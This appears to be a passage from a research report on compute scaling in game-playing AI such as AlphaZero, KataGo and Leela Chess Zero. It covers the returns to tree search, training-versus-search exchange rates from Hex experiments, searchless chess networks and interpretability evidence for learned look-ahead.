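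Part of the difference comes from the rating scale. Silver and colleagues point out that strong chess players draw so often that their ratings are closer together than those in Go or shogi. A program that finds better moves but only turns losses into draws, or still draws, gains fewer points than in a game that always has a winner.

The chess rates also depend on what counts as playing without search. To play with the value output alone, the program has to evaluate the position after every legal move and choose the move that leaves the opponent worst off. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so the "value only" player makes about 30 evaluations per move, which is already a small search by the definition used here.

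Compared with this player, 400 simulations take only 13 times as much work, or 1.12 orders of magnitude more. AlphaZero's gain of 478 points is then 425 points per tenfold increase in work, and Leela's gain of 440 is 391. Changing the baseline raises AlphaZero's rate by 60% and Leela's by 80%, although neither program plays any differently.

Both baselines are valid, but the policy-only one is easier to interpret. The value-only player uses 30 evaluations to check every legal chess move once, even though most of those moves are bad and a tree search would skip them. It is therefore probably weaker than a 30-simulation search, so comparing against it overstates how much the later simulations help. The problem would be worse in Go, where a value-only player would have to try about 250 moves.

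### How quickly the returns fall

The fullest measurements come from a small chess system. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained an AlphaZero-style program from scratch for two and a half days on a single machine with eight GPUs. Its network has 6.3 million parameters, less than a quarter as many as AlphaZero's. Braun then played the network against Stockfish 13, a conventional chess engine, at a series of search budgets. Stockfish examined a fixed number of positions per move, for which there are published ratings. Each match had 100 games, with each side playing both colours from 50 openings.

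| Searches per move | Elo rating | Gain per tenfold since previous row | Positions per move for the closest Stockfish opponent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,658 | – | 1,000 |
| 100 | 2,456 | 399 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 | 50,000 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 | 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 | 200,000 |

The program gains 1,593 points as the number of searches increases 100,000-fold, an average of 319 points per tenfold increase or 96 per doubling. This average doesn't describe any part of the curve well, because the program gains over 400 points for every tenfold increase up to 1,000 searches and fewer than 200 after that.

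The ratings are uncertain by about 50 points either way, and some by more. At 100 searches, for example, a match against a weaker version of Stockfish gave a rating of 2,328 instead of 2,456. An error of that size could reverse the order of the first two gains, but it is unlikely to explain the large drop after 1,000 searches.

Braun also ran the two largest searches in parallel to save time, exploring 4 and 16 lines at once. Parallel search is a little worse than the same number of searches in sequence, because the program chooses each line before the others have finished. Exploring 16 lines in parallel lost about 45 points with 1,000 searches and about 235 with 100. Braun expects the loss to shrink as the search grows. Even with 45 points added back to the last row, the final tenfold increase in search would gain less than half as many points as the first.

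In a separate test, Braun held one network and its opponent fixed and varied only the amount of search. The score rose from 32% at 200 visits to 54% at 400 and 75% at 1,600. The first doubling gained about 158 Elo points and the next two about 82 each. At 600 visits, the program already chose the same move as a 10,000-visit search in 72% of positions.

DeepMind's final AlphaZero paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), suggests that the returns to search are lower still at tournament time controls. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds a move, enough for AlphaZero to search millions of positions on a typical move. Against the chess engine Stockfish 8, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839, a lead of only about 52 Elo points. AlphaZero still won the match when it had a tenth of the time and Stockfish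 had the full amount, so the tenfold cut must have lowered its rating by less than about 52 points.

Shogi has few draws, and the same paper's results give a higher rate there. AlphaZero won 91% of its games against the shogi engine Elmo with full time and 46% with a hundredth of that time. The difference is about 430 rating points for a hundredfold change in time, or about 215 per tenfold. So the very low chess figure probably reflects how often chess games are drawn as much as it reflects the effect of search.

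In simpler games, the gains from more search stop or nearly stop. *AlphaDDA* (2021) reports no significant gain for an AlphaZero program beyond about 40 simulations in Connect 4, or beyond about 200 in Othello. *AlphaViT* (2024) tested tree search without a neural network in Connect 4 on a large board. The program's rating rose up to 1,600 simulations, did not improve at 3,200, and was only about 30 points higher at 6,400. Search can't improve on perfect play, and programs get close to perfect play sooner in small games. The tests may also have lacked strong enough opponents, since a program that already beats nearly everyone in the pool has little room to raise its rating.

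The evidence here does not show where the gains from more search stop in Go. AlphaGo Zero gained an average of about 500 points per tenfold increase in simulations, but the evidence from chess suggests that this average is a poor guide to what the program would gain from another tenfold increase beyond 40,000.

### Can the ratings be trusted?

The 2,130-point gap might be too large, because most of the players in DeepMind's tournament were versions of AlphaGo. Related programs tend to evaluate positions in similar ways, so a version that looks slightly further ahead can beat another very reliably without being that much better against other opponents. Silver and colleagues call this "self-play bias" and added the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol to the data, because AlphaGo's ratings would otherwise have been unrealistically high. Those matches tie the lower part of the scale to human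 players, but no human has a rating anywhere near 5,185, so the upper part still depends on games between programs.

AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating is 327 points higher than AlphaGo Master's, which implies that it should win 87% of their games. In a separate match with two hours per side, it won 89 out of 100. This result supports the ratings, but it tests only one gap on the scale, between two programs that both search. Adding several gaps together assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, A will beat C by the combined margin.

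That assumption can produce large errors. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* estimates AlphaZero's human rating at 800 simulations by comparing it with weaker programs whose level against people is roughly known. Using GnuGo for the comparison gives 3,174, which is around the top 300 in the world. Using Pachi, another older program, gives 3,419 or 3,813 depending on how much Pachi searches, and the higher figure is close to the best human's rating. The 639 points between the lowest and highest estimates are more than AlphaGo Zero gains from a tenfold increase in search.

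Elo ratings also hide weaknesses that particular opponents can exploit, and search repairs some of these much better than others. The same paper describes an opponent trained to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ends the game. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the raw network. The trick stopped working once KataGo searched at least 32 visits per move. A human expert used a second strategy, which involves a ring of connected stones, to beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, while they searched 100,000 visits per move.

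Passing too early loses immediately, so even a short search can find the mistake. The ring is probably harder because the network also misjudges the positions at the end of its search, so a longer search mostly adds more wrong evaluations. A program can therefore have a superhuman rating and gain hundreds of points from every tenfold increase in search, but still lose to a person who knows where it goes wrong.

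### Why positions per second are not a measure of compute

In chess, AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second while Stockfish examined 70 million, about 875 times as many. This is the evidence people usually give when they describe AlphaZero as searching very little, as they often do. The final paper revised the speeds to 60,000 and 60 million. DeepMind (2018) also published a graphic of the search behind each decision, with hundreds of moves for a human grandmaster, tens of thousands for AlphaZero and tens of millions for a conventional engine. AlphaZero's figure corresponds to about a second of search, and its match games allowed far more time than that.

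The comparison is accurate as a count of positions. When AlphaZero beat Stockfish using a tenth of Stockfish's time, it examined about one position for every 10,000 that Stockfish examined.

But AlphaZero does far more work on each position. Its chess network has 27.6 million parameters and applies nearly all of them at each of the 64 squares. With two operations for each use of a parameter, one evaluation takes about

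2 × 27.6 million × 64 ≈ 3.5 × 10^9 FLOP.

Stockfish 8 evaluated a position by adding up weighted features that human experts had designed, such as the number of pieces on each side and the safety of the king. In the 2017 match it ran on 64 processor threads. If each thread ran at three billion clock cycles a second, Stockfish had about 2,700 cycles for each of the 70 million positions it searched per second. AlphaZero's evaluation takes over a million times as many operations.

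Multiplying the operations per position by the number of positions searched each second gives about 2.8 × 10^14 operations a second for AlphaZero. Stockfish had about 1.9 × 10^11 processor cycles a second. A processor can do several operations in one cycle, so the true ratio is lower than these figures suggest, but AlphaZero very likely did at least a hundred times as much arithmetic as Stockfish, even though it searched fewer positions. It could do this because it ran on TPUs, which do neural network arithmetic very quickly and which Stockfish could not use.

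The two programs also use the positions they search differently. Stockfish uses alpha-beta search, which skips any line it can prove will not affect the choice of move. The value of a move depends on a single position at the end of the best line, so one badly wrong evaluation can decide the result. AlphaZero averages the values of all the positions it reaches through a move, and Silver and colleagues suggest this lets many of the network's errors cancel out.

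Even for one pair of programs, the number of Stockfish positions equivalent to one AlphaZero-style evaluation changes with the amount of search. In Braun's matches, the raw network, using one evaluation, played slightly worse than Stockfish with 1,000 positions. Each network search equaled about 100 Stockfish positions at 100 searches, about 10 at 10,000, and only about 2 at 100,000. As both sides searched more, Stockfish gained more from each doubling of search than the network did.

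DeepMind had found the opposite in 2017, when AlphaZero gained more than Stockfish from extra thinking time. Braun's network is much smaller than AlphaZero's, and it played against a much later version of Stockfish. Either of these could explain the different result.

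## How much extra training can search replace?

DeepMind could have made AlphaGo Zero stronger with more training instead of more search. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones measured how much training a given amount of search can replace by varying both in the game of Hex and recording which combinations played equally well. In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Games can't end in a draw, and on small boards a program can learn to play perfectly with little compute.

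### The Hex experiment

Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero models of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and kept 2,800 snapshots from various stages of training, each with a known amount of training compute. During training, the models searched 64 nodes per move, where a node is one position in the search tree and takes about as much compute as one simulation. At test time, Jones gave the snapshots trees of 1 to 512 nodes and rated their play on an Elo scale with perfect play at zero. Any difference between one snapshot's ratings therefore comes from search alone.

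At a fixed tree size, the best player for each training budget gained about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in training compute, until it came close to perfect play. A 500-point lead means winning about 95% of games. Players needed more compute to reach the same strength on larger boards, and the increase was regular enough for Jones to predict results on larger boards from those on smaller ones.

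A chart of search compute against training compute, both on logarithmic scales, shows how one can replace the other. Each curve on the chart joins the combinations that reach the same rating. In Hex, these curves slope downwards and are nearly straight. Each tenfold increase in training compute reduced the search compute needed for a given rating by a factor of about 15. At that rate, a player that needs 225 nodes would need only 15 after ten times as much training, and a single node after a hundred times as much.

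Fifteenfold is 1.18 orders of magnitude. Along one curve, then, a program that gives up some factor of search needs

extra training = (search given up)^(1/1.18) ≈ (search given up)^0.85.

Giving up a hundredfold search, for example, takes about 50 times more training.

The straight line ends in both directions. Search can't shrink below one node, because the program must evaluate at least one position to pick a move. Beyond that point, more training still makes the player stronger, but there is no search left to remove. In the other direction, a larger tree helps each network less and less until it stops helping, and the curve of equal performance becomes vertical. A program with too little training therefore can't always make up for it by searching longer.

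Strength approaches the plateau predictably. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fits a smoothly bending curve to Jones's results for one small network, which uses about 4.12 million FLOP per node. The curve accurately predicted strength at search budgets outside the range used for the fit.

### Why one can stand in for the other

A tenfold increase in training compute trades for roughly a fifteenfold increase in search compute, but the absolute amounts differ enormously. AlphaGo Zero's training took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and its five-second search took about 1.3 × 10^15. Ten times the training would take an extra 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Fifteen times the search would take an extra 1.8 × 10^16 FLOP per move, about 150 million times less.

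Jones's explanation is that search has to optimise for only one case, while training has to optimise for all of them. A search during a Hex game only has to find a good move in the current position, whereas training that improves the network in one kind of position must not make it worse in others.

Jones also offers a toy model of why compute wins games. Each player draws random numbers, as many as it has units of compute, and the player with the highest number wins. Suppose player A draws a numbers and player B draws b. All a + b numbers come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the highest, and A wins with probability

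a / (a + b).

A player with twice its opponent's compute therefore wins 2/3 of the time. We can think of each draw as a strategy the player has considered, and the player who has considered more strategies has probably found a better one.

In this model the odds of winning equal the ratio of compute, which gives 400 Elo points per tenfold increase, or 120 per doubling. Jones's measured 500 points per tenfold gives about 150 per doubling and a win rate of 70%, so the model is close but slightly too low. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, describe the mismatch with an exponent α:

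odds of A beating B = (A's compute / B's compute)^α.

The toy model requires the exponent α to be 1, but Jones's data give about 1.3. The exponent equals the Elo gain from a tenfold increase in compute, divided by 400. The value from the data may be higher because a learning program builds on its earlier attempts, whereas the toy player's draws are independent. The model also treats all compute alike, so it can explain the 2/3 rule but not the exchange rate of 15.

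### AlphaGo Zero's search in units of training

Applied to Go, the Hex rate gives an estimate of how much more training AlphaGo Zero's raw network would need to play as well as the full program. The lower estimates of its five-second search budget were 10,000 and 20,000 simulations. For 10,000, which is four orders of magnitude:

4 / 1.18 ≈ 3.4, and 10^3.4 ≈ 2,500.

| Simulations per move | Orders of magnitude of search | Orders of magnitude of training | Training multiplier |
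| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 2,500 |
| 20,000 | 4.3 | 3.7 | 4,500 |
| 40,000 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 8,200 |

Matching the gain from search through training alone would take roughly 2,500 to 4,500 times more training compute, or about 8,000 times more if the best guess of 40,000 simulations is right. At the lower two budgets, training a raw network to a rating of 5,185 would take between 7 × 10^26 and 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP.

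This is a conjecture, because it applies a rate from Hex to a much larger game and a much larger search. Jones's search trees went up to 512 nodes, a range of 2.7 orders of magnitude, and the conversion needs at least four. A 512-node search with the small network, which uses 4.12 million FLOP per node, also takes only about 2 × 10^9 FLOP, a sixteenth of what AlphaGo Zero uses to evaluate one position. Nobody has published the same experiment for Go, varying both training and search over a wide range. In *AutoGo*, Eric Jang reports only "preliminary" signs that Go networks improve predictably with both.

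*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* allows a rough check, because it reports a match between a 2022 KataGo network without search and an older one that used 1,600 visits of search per move. The newer network won 27 of 3,200 games, so it was about 823 Elo points weaker. Training the newer network took at least 15,881 GPU-days. The older network is about as strong as the best one in Wu's original KataGo work, which took 1.4 GPU-years, so the newer one probably had about 31 times as much training.

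The older network would need somewhere between 34 and 150 visits to play level with its successor. KataGo's measured gains range from about 490 to 800 points per tenfold increase in search, and at those rates a difference of 823 points corresponds to cutting the 1,600 visits to that range. About 31 times more training therefore replaced a search of that size, and the Hex rate predicts 57 visits.

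But the newer network is also larger, and each evaluation takes almost five times as much compute. Measured in FLOP, the reduction is only about 7- to 31-fold, less than the Hex rate predicts. The check also covers only a 31-fold increase in training, far short of 2,500-fold.

Better training methods can replace some of the extra compute. Wu found that KataGo learned about 50 times as efficiently as ELF. At the Hex rate, that gain is worth about a hundredfold increase in search. If methods kept improving, a developer could therefore match the strength of a network with 2,500 times more training using a smaller increase in hardware.

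### Different rates in other games

Neumann and Gros tested how training compute affects playing strength in Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players try to line up five pieces and rotate a quarter of the board after each turn. They trained AlphaZero players with networks of many sizes, repeated every run six times, and rated 1,326 players in Connect Four and 714 in Pentago. All of the players used 300 search simulations per move.

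In both games the exponent α was 0.55, which means about 220 Elo points for every tenfold increase in training compute. A player with twice its opponent's training compute would win about 59% of games, compared with 67% in the toy model and 70% in Hex. The agreement between the two games is striking because they have little in common, with at most 7 moves per turn in Connect Four and up to 288 in Pentago. But the Elo gain in both is less than half of what Jones found, and Neumann and Gros could not say why. They suggest that the type of game or the network design may matter. Jones made networks deeper as well as wider, while they only made them wider.

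In a third game, Oware, the exponent was 0.37, or about 150 points per tenfold increase, though the largest networks didn't train properly. Neumann and Gros (2024) investigated this failure in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* and found that in both Oware and Checkers, larger networks played worse past a certain size.

Both games remove pieces from the board until few are left, so the same few endings recur often in the training data. In Oware, the large networks got better at these easy endings but worse at the opening, where good judgement matters more. Go and chess don't shrink to a small set of endings, so they may avoid the problem. The rules of a game can change how much a program gains from training, but no full theory predicts the effect.

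This makes the Go conversion less reliable. A forecaster could skip the exchange rate and directly estimate how much more training would add the 2,130 points that AlphaGo Zero gains from search. At Jones's rate of 500 points per tenfold increase in training, it would take about 18,000 times more. At 220 points, it would take about five billion times more. Both estimates are probably wrong, because the gain per tenfold increase would not stay constant over such a large range, but the gap between them shows how much the result depends on which board game the rate comes from.

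More training also calls for a larger network, which reduces the compute saved by dropping search. Neumann and Gros found that the best number of parameters grows as roughly the 0.62 power of training compute, and *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) also reports a power law. With an exponent of 0.62, the best network for 2,500 times more training compute would be about 130 times larger. One evaluation of that network would take as much compute as 130 evaluations of the old one, so replacing a 10,000-simulation search with a single evaluation would cut compute per move by a factor of about 80.

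Since Jones's exchange rate compares compute with compute, a smaller saving in compute per move should need less extra training. Solving for training and network size together gives about 170 times more training and a network 24 times larger. The figure of 2,500 applies if the new player can use no more compute per move than a single evaluation of the original network, and a network of that size might plateau before it gets that much training. The figure of 170 is even more speculative because it mixes a rate from Hex with an exponent from Connect Four, but it shows that playing without search is a different target from using 10,000 times less compute per move.

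If Neumann and Gros's rule for network size holds in Go, AlphaGo Zero's network was up to a hundred times too small for its training budget. But a smaller network can search more positions in the same time, which helps when thinking time is short. Neumann and Gros showed this in Connect Four by giving fully trained players the same compute per move. Larger networks won up to a certain size, beyond which they could run too few simulations. That size increased with the compute available per move.

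Extra training seems to replace less search in chess, though the evidence is thin. In *Efficient Thinking*, a white paper posted on a chess programming forum, Alsakka (2026) trained a network of 3.45 million parameters on positions that Stockfish had evaluated. Eight times as much training data added about 90 Elo points, and each doubling of search beyond 800 simulations added about 55. Eight times the data therefore helped about as much as three times the search. However, the ratings are uncertain by around 100 points, which is more than the gain from the data. Getting a training signal from Stockfish's evaluations also takes much less computation than getting one from self-play.

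Alsakka also gives an example of how hard it is to establish that two programs perform equally. On a rating ladder with a margin of error of 89 points either way, a modified search seemed to match the ordinary one in a fifth of the time. In a direct match over thousands of games, the modified search was about 200 points weaker at the same number of simulations. At Jones's rate of 500 points per tenfold increase in training, an error of 200 points would change an estimate of equivalent training by a factor of 2.5.

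### How far the exchange stretches

In *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (2023), Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of the research group Epoch AI repeated and extended Jones's experiment. They modeled strength as the sum of two fitted S-shaped curves, one a function of training compute and the other a function of search. The exchange rate between training and search therefore varies with how steep each curve is at the program's current amounts of training compute and search.

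For weak Hex players, a tenfold increase in training replaced about a fortyfold increase in search. For strong players, replacing 1.1 orders of magnitude of search took 1.6 of training, so a tenfold increase in training replaced only about a fivefold increase in search. Jones's fifteenfold figure lies between the two. Search is harder to replace near perfect play because larger networks alone stopped improving about 500 points short of it, and only searching more nodes could close the gap. At perfect play, training and search can no longer be traded for each other, and a single combination uses the least of both.

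The answer for Go therefore depends on how close AlphaGo Zero is to perfect play, which nobody knows. Searching with 10,000 simulations would replace a roughly 300-fold increase in training at the weak-player rate, and a roughly 660,000-fold increase at the strong-player rate.

Villalobos and Atkinson also measured how far the exchange could go before it became very inefficient, which they define as a marginal rate worse than 6 to 1. In Hex, it never covered more than 1.6 orders of magnitude of either kind of compute. The Go conversion assumes more than twice as many orders of magnitude. Go might allow a longer exchange than Hex on a small board, since the limit in Hex comes partly from players approaching perfection, and KataGo was still gaining strength at thousands of visits. But Hex is the only game in which researchers have mapped the exchange in detail, and they have not seen search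 replace thousands of times more training there.

Tree search is one of several ways to trade training compute for inference compute. Epoch AI's report compares it with others, mostly in language and image models. The spans below are in orders of magnitude.

| Technique | Training compute | Inference compute | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tree search, in Hex | 1.6 | 1.6 | Disappears near perfect play |
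| Changing the balance between network size and training data | 1.2 | 0.7 | Mostly useful for saving inference compute |
| Pruning, which deletes the least important parameters and retrains | about 1 | about 1 | Can't save training compute |
| Sampling many answers when checking them is expensive | 1 | 1.45 | More samples eventually stop helping |
| Sampling many answers when checking them is cheap | 3–4 | 5–6 | Seen only in coding and formal mathematics |

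Most of these techniques cut either training or inference compute by about a factor of ten, but increase the other by somewhat more than that. Some work in only one direction. For example, language model developers already choose network sizes that keep training compute low, so changing the size can reduce inference compute but can save little training compute.

The last two rows differ only in the quality of the verifier. If answers are easy to check, each extra sample is another chance to succeed. If a program has to choose a few candidates without knowing which are right, it will sometimes discard the correct answer, and generating more candidates eventually stops helping. The figures for easy checking are the least certain in the table because they rest on one set of coding results, which Villalobos and Atkinson extrapolated over twice the range of the data. They also saw the gains from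 sampling level off on an easier set of mathematics problems.

A developer can also combine techniques. In Hex, combining tree search with a change in the balance between network size and data gave a span nearly equal to the sum of their separate spans. Techniques that work in the same way add less when combined. Pruning a network and training a smaller one for longer both save compute by reducing the number of parameters, so whichever is applied second has fewer to remove. Villalobos and Atkinson expect combinations to save two or three orders of magnitude in most cases. They doubt that even new techniques would raise the total above three or four, except where checking an answer takes little compute.

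## Can a trained network play well without search?

In chess, developers have trained networks to play well without tree search, which tests directly what the Go conversion only estimates. In the best-known attempt, Ruoss and colleagues took 10 million human games, containing about 530 million different positions, from the chess website Lichess. For every legal move in every position, they had Stockfish 16 search for 50 milliseconds and estimate the player's chance of winning. This produced 15.3 billion labels and would have taken one copy of Stockfish 8,864 days. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the labels. Their largest version has 270 million parameters.

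The program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest predicted chance of winning, without examining the opponent's replies. It can't rely on memorised positions, because almost every game soon reaches a position that is missing from the training data. In a test set of 10,000 chess puzzles, only 1.33% of the positions appeared in the training data, yet the network found the whole solution to 95.4% of the puzzles. AlphaZero solved 95.6% with 400 simulations per move.

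Checking about 30 moves is still a small search, but later networks play as well or better with a single evaluation.

### Why the same network has two ratings

The 270-million-parameter network earned a rating of 2,895 in blitz (fast games) against humans on Lichess, but only 2,299 against other programs there. Its rating in a tournament between chess programs is also 2,299, because Ruoss and colleagues set the tournament's scale by giving the network the rating it had earned against Lichess programs. The tournament therefore measures the gaps between programs but doesn't independently confirm the network's rating.

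"Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search" suggests three reasons why its network's Lichess rating is almost 600 points higher against humans than against programs. Humans and programs rarely play each other on Lichess, so their ratings may not be comparable. A chess master who looked at the games noticed that the network makes occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may punish more reliably than people do. Humans also tend to resign lost positions, while programs play on, which hurts the network because it is bad at finishing games it is winning.

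The network has trouble finishing won games because Ruoss and colleagues labeled every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, whether it took three moves or five. The network also has no record of its earlier moves, so it can switch back and forth between two winning plans and complete neither. The researchers worked around this by using search. If the network gave each of its top five moves more than a 99% chance of winning, and Stockfish's evaluation agreed, the program played Stockfish's choice.

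The rating against humans is based on only 174 blitz games. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) avoids calling such networks grandmasters, because nobody has tested them at the slow time controls where people earn that title. Human opponents also have little time to search in blitz, which probably inflates the rating of a program that doesn't search.

### The gap to the engine it imitates

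The version of Stockfish that made the labels has a rating of 2,711 in the tournament, 412 points above the network. With that gap, Stockfish should score about 91% against the network. The network has therefore not learned everything that Stockfish gains from search.

A stronger teacher doesn't seem to help. Ruoss and colleagues trained small networks on labels from Stockfish, and letting Stockfish search ten times as long for each label made no clear difference. The network solved 84.0% of puzzles when Stockfish had 0.05 seconds per label and 83.3% when it had 0.5 seconds.

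Larger networks play better, but the gains shrink as the networks grow. Going from 9 million parameters to 136 million raised the rating from 2,025 to 2,259, and doubling the size again added only 40 points. At 40 points per doubling, closing the gap would take about ten more doublings, or a thousand times as many parameters. This estimate is very loose, because each rating is uncertain by about 15 points and the gains might keep shrinking.

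The form of the labels matters too. Among small networks trained on equal numbers of examples, one that learned only Stockfish's best move in each position was about 250 points weaker than one that learned the values of moves. A search produces information about bad moves as well as good ones, and a network trained only on the final choice misses most of that information.

### Better networks with less compute

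*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) reports a slightly higher rating with about a thirtieth of the compute per move. Its network, Chessformer, treats each of the 64 squares as a separate input and learns how squares relate to each other. A standard transformer for text usually gives more weight to nearby items, which works poorly for chess because a bishop can attack a piece in the opposite corner of the board. Monroe and Chalmers trained Chessformer on games that Leela Chess Zero had played against itself.

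*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) improved the design by letting these relations between squares change with the position. Like AlphaZero's network, its 191-million-parameter network can play from its policy output alone or its value output alone.

| Player | Evaluations per move | Rating | Operations per move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ruoss and colleagues, 270 million parameters | one per legal move | 2,299 | 427 billion |
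| Chessformer, 2024 | 1 | 2,347 | 12.8 billion |
| Chessformer, 2026 | 1 | 2,374 | 7.6 billion |
| Chessformer, 2026 | one per legal move | 2,466 | 152 billion |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 400 | 2,470 | 708 billion |

All the ratings are on a scale where Ruoss and colleagues' network is rated 2,299, but they come from three different sets of games, and the 2026 Chessformer's ratings are uncertain by nearly 40 points. The operation counts assume 20 legal moves in a position. A multiplication and the addition that follows it appear to be counted as one operation, so the counts would double in FLOP as measured elsewhere in this report. The AlphaZero count is 400 times Monroe and Chalmers's count for one evaluation.

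The table shows that a program can use a lot of compute even without search. Ruoss and colleagues' searchless program uses 60% as many operations per move as AlphaZero with 400 simulations, and is 171 points weaker. The 2026 Chessformer is much stronger evidence for learning, because with one evaluation per move it comes within about 100 points of AlphaZero with 400 simulations while using roughly a hundredth as many operations.

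Most of this gain came from the design of the network. Monroe and colleagues compared Chessformer with an older Leela network of a different type but almost the same size. With one evaluation per move, Chessformer was 278 points stronger and used fewer operations. When both networks were used with full search, Chessformer was still more than 100 points stronger, and Leela won several computer chess tournaments against fields that included Stockfish. Better learning therefore improved play both with and without search. But Leela with an earlier network and 400 simulations is rated 2,858 on this scale, almost 500 points above the best single-evaluation player.

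### Training on results instead of on search

All of these networks learned by imitating a search. Miłosz and colleagues give two reasons why a program that will play without search should learn differently. Leela's training targets record how often the search visited each move, including moves it tried and rejected, so they are only an approximate guide to which move is best. The training positions also come from games between programs that search, but a program without search makes different mistakes and reaches different positions.

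Researchers trained the released Chessformer network further on games against itself, with no tree search in training or in play. After each move, the program compared the network's new estimate of the result with its estimate before the move. If the player's expected score rose from 0.50 to 0.56, for example, training made that move more likely. When a game ended, the real result replaced the new estimate.

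This kind of training can settle on a few favourite moves and stop trying others. To prevent that, Miłosz and colleagues add a penalty for drifting away from the original network:

D = Σ_a π₀(a) log(π₀(a) / π(a))

Here π₀(a) is the original network's probability for move a, and π(a) is the new network's. If the original network gave a move 20% and the new one gives it 0.2%, that move adds 0.2 × ln(100), or about 0.92, to the penalty. Moves that had almost no probability in the original network barely affect the penalty. In a run without the penalty, the network ended up putting 99.9% of its probability on one sequence for the first two moves of each side.

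The best run gained 16.6 ± 8.3 points over the original 2,374. In 1,000 games against the original network, it won 361, drew 318 and lost 321, a score of 52%. This small gain is probably an overestimate, because it is the best result from many configurations. The training used very little compute, roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP for about two million positions, counting each position as six evaluations' worth of work. Training the 2024 Chessformer used thousands of times more.

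The extra training mostly reordered moves that the network already rated highly. On a set of puzzles, the original network chose wrongly in 6,840 positions, and in 71% of them the correct move was its second choice. Training fixed 1,595 of these errors, but none of the 390 in which the original network had given the correct move less than a 5% chance. The run therefore does not show how strong a network could become with no search anywhere in its history, because it began with a network that had learned from billions of searched positions which moves to consider.

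Miłosz and colleagues also trained a copy of the network directly on puzzle solutions. Its puzzle score rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its rating fell by 258 points. Ruoss and colleagues' network and AlphaZero have nearly equal puzzle scores, but given this result, that is weak evidence that they play equally well.

### Where the search went

A searchless program does not search during the game, but its training may have depended on an enormous amount of search. Monroe and Chalmers used 500 million games of roughly 200 positions each, in which Leela searched 600 nodes per move. That comes to

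500 million × 200 × 600 = 6 × 10^13 evaluations.

Leela's network at the time had around 100 million parameters. If it used nearly all of them at each of the 64 squares, playing the games took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, more than twice as much as AlphaGo Zero's entire 40-day run. Learning from the games took only about 10^21 FLOP. Training used only about 15 billion of the 100 billion available positions, but searching just those would still have taken about a hundred times as much compute as learning from them.

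Ruoss and colleagues' network has a very different balance between learning and search. Training it took about 5 × 10^21 FLOP. Stockfish ran for 8,864 days to label the training data, which is about 2 × 10^18 processor cycles at three billion cycles per second. Even if Stockfish did ten operations per cycle, training the network used over 200 times as much arithmetic as the search that produced the labels.

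So although the two searchless networks have similar ratings, one depends on far more search than learning, and the other on the reverse. The difference comes mainly from their teachers, since Leela does far more arithmetic per position than Stockfish. A forecaster who knew only how the trained networks choose their moves could not tell which one depended more on search.

### Looking ahead inside a network

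The network might also do something like search within a single evaluation. A transformer processes the position in a series of layers, and later layers could in principle work out the consequences of moves that earlier layers picked out. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tested for this in a 15-layer Leela network with 109 million parameters.

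"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" tests whether Leela Chess Zero's network considers future moves when it plays without search. From 900,000 puzzles, the study kept 22,500 that this network solved but a weaker one did not, because the harder positions seemed more likely to need calculation. In one example, White gives up a knight on the square g6, a Black pawn has to take it, and White's rook then moves to h4 with checkmate. The knight move only makes sense because of the rook move, so if the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

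The researchers ran four tests:

- They altered each position slightly so that the best move changed, ran the network on both versions, and copied its internal values for one square from the altered run into the original one. Copying the values for the square of the later move (h4 in the example) at the tenth layer reduced the odds of the correct first move by a factor of about 6.5. That would turn a 50% probability into 13%. The most influential of the squares unrelated to the solution had a much smaller effect.
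- They blocked a single connection that carries information from the square of the later move to the square of the first. In more than 10% of the puzzles, this was enough to turn a 50% probability into 18% or less. Blocking the other 4,095 connections in the same component together had much less effect.
- Some components of the network link squares that a particular piece can move between. The researchers blocked information leaving the square of the later move in the components for the piece that would land there. This had an equally large effect in 60% of the puzzles they tested. Doing the same in the components for other pieces did little.
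- They trained a simple predictor to read the player's next move but one from the network's internal values. It found the destination square 92% of the time. On a network with random parameters it managed 15%.

The predictor shows that the network contains information about the later move, and the other tests show that the network uses this information to choose the first move. This is strong evidence of look-ahead along one line of play. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines, which they would call search. They also studied only difficult positions that the network solved. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, and the results were weaker in the rest.

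The essay *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* disputes how much can be concluded from these results. A network could have learned "knight sacrifice, pawn takes, rook mates" as one pattern from many similar games. It would need the rook's square to recognise the pattern, so blocking that information would damage its choice of move just as it would if the network were searching ahead. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need positions where familiar patterns and calculation lead to different moves.

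### Several candidate moves at once

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how BT4, a later Leela network that uses the Chessformer design, processes competing moves. They replaced its layers with approximations made of many small components, most of which are inactive in any given position. They could then switch off individual components, or copy them to another square, and see which moves became more or less likely.

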